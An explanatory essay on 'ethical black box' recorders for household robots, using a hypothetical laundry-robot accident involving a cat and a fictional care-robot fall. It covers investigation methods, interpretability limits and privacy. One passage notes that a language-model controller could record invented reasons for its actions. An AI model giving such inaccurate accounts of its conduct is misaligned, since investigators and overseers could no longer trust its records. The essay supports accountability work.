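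*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for such recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. Each record includes the time and a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents that helps show whether they have changed. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft has fields for camera images, sound, touch, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions and reasons, but all of these are optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any images or decisions.

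The recorder's field for reasons needs particular care because the robot's own controller fills it in. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Winfield, Robohub, 2021) gives the example of a robot that turns left by 40 degrees and records the reason "avoid obstacle right". If the controller is a hand-written program that turns left whenever a sensor detects something on the right, the reason is true. If the controller is a language model, the recorder securely stores whatever reason the model writes, even if it is invented.

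Designers also have to decide how far back the record should go. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may hold only 30 seconds. An owner might not find the cat until the wash ends an hour later, by which time a 30-second recorder would have overwritten everything useful. The robot could avoid this by keeping its record of each load until someone empties the drum.

### Investigating a robot accident

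bidt's *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post by Jirotka for a Bavarian research institute, stresses that a recorder is useful only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, set out how such an investigation could work. The investigators gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and recommend remedies. To analyse the facts, they build a diagram of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

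In their invented example, Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. The robot, which should have called for help, is wandering around the flat.

The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner, among others, and examine the robot's records for the previous 24 hours. The records show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home. Its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data, and it never detected the fall. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably hadn't understood the problem. The cleaner says she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but this made no difference because the bracelet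 relied on the same hub.

The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend a backup connection through the mobile network, fault reports that go to an engineer instead of Rose, and a hub that can make emergency calls itself. They also advise the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot. The records alone wouldn't have revealed the disinfectant, and the witnesses couldn't have described the failing connection. The accident is fictional, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that the method works. The team planned to try it on staged accidents with real robots and volunteers.

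An investigation of the laundry accident would also have to explain why the robot put the cat in the drum and why the wash started. The robot would not have put the cat in the drum if it had labelled the cat correctly, or if it had weighed the bundle and stopped. The wash would not have started if the robot had waited for permission. An investigator who looked only at the wrong label would miss two precautions, weighing the bundle and waiting for permission, that could work even when the label is wrong.

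It is less clear who would investigate. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of no official body that investigated robot accidents, so a family could only contact the manufacturer. They suggest a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. They also want investigators to focus on learning, as in aviation, where nobody may use the information gathered to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This encourages witnesses to be honest, but a family seeking compensation may need the same evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to give the family the robot's records and keep only the interviews with staff confidential.

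### What a record of the laundry accident would need

A useful record would contain at least the following:

| Data | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The owner's words and the robot's transcript of them | Whether the owner asked it to load the machine or also to run it |
| Images from before each grasp and before the door closed | Whether the cat was visible, and when |
| Every label considered, with its score and the threshold in force | Whether "cat" was a close second to "sweater" |
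| Force readings from the wrist | Whether the bundle was too heavy or moved |
| Motor commands and actual positions | Whether the arm did what the software told it to |
| Written reasons, and whether the model wrote them before or after choosing the action | Whether the reasons could have influenced the action |
| Commands to the washing machine, and who or what sent them | Who or what started the wash |
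| The exact version and settings of the software | Whether the robot makes the same choice again with the same images |

Developers have their own reasons to keep much of this data. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recordings of a robot's sensors, behaviour, settings and control variables, along with software to replay them, because a failure can happen too fast for an operator to follow.

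The maker has to keep the software version the robot was running at the time of the accident, ideally with any random numbers it used, so that engineers can rerun the original decision. If they erased the cat from the old images but ran them through an updated version, they would be testing a different network from the one that controlled the robot when it washed the cat.

### What the record could not show

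*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that a recording of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, because the recording can show which rule applied. A neural network may have no such rule. The recording could show that the network scored "sweater" at 0.60 and "cat" at 0.36, but not what in the image led to those scores. Storing all the network's internal numbers wouldn't help by itself, because nobody would know what most of them meant.

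Researchers are starting to interpret some of these numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MIND, which breaks a VLA's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. MIND gives a feature a name, such as "gripper near bowl", only if the name is accurate almost every time the feature is active. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a video can't show whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND classifies the error as a decision to close too early.

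Ahmed and colleagues checked that some of these features affect movement. When they forced a feature on in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for in 12 of 14 types of movement. But MIND's written diagnosis identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases with OpenVLA, and in 3 of 8 on a real robot. MIND can also use only names from a list that the researchers wrote beforehand. If the list didn't include animals, MIND couldn't reveal that part of the network had detected the cat.

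Reruns are also limited because they can't reproduce how the cat would have reacted to a different movement. The further a rerun departs from the original events, the more it relies on a simulation. It can still show that the robot would have left the cat alone in better light, which may be enough for the maker to fix the problem and for the family to judge whether the maker should have foreseen it.

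### The cost to privacy

Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle to recording than storage space. One compressed image of 100 kilobytes every second adds up to about 8.6 gigabytes a day, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. But the card would hold a day of family life, including visitors and children who never agreed to be recorded.

Sinha and colleagues warn that household robots' sensors have constant access to intimate spaces, and cite a Roomba robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. They also note that many of the models that control robots are too large to run on the robot itself and must run on remote computers, so images may leave the home even if the robot has no recorder. A recorder adds to this risk because it keeps images that someone could later steal, copy or demand.

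Much of the evidence about the cat can be collected without filming the household. The most useful images show what is in the gripper and the drum, and neither view needs to include much of the room. The robot could start recording when it opens the washing machine, keep no audio except the instruction, and delete everything a day after someone empties the drum without reporting a problem. A recorder like this seems worth having in a robot that can start a wash by itself. Continuous video and sound from every room would be much harder to justify, even though they would sometimes reveal more, such as a child putting the cat in the machine before the robot arrived.

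Somebody also has to control access to the record. If the maker could open it without the owner's agreement, it could watch its customers or get rid of files that count against it. An owner able to delete the record alone could destroy evidence that they ignored a warning to check the drum. The robot could encrypt the record so that unlocking it requires either a court or the maker and owner together. A visitor whose cat had died would still need the court's help if the maker and owner refused to open it.
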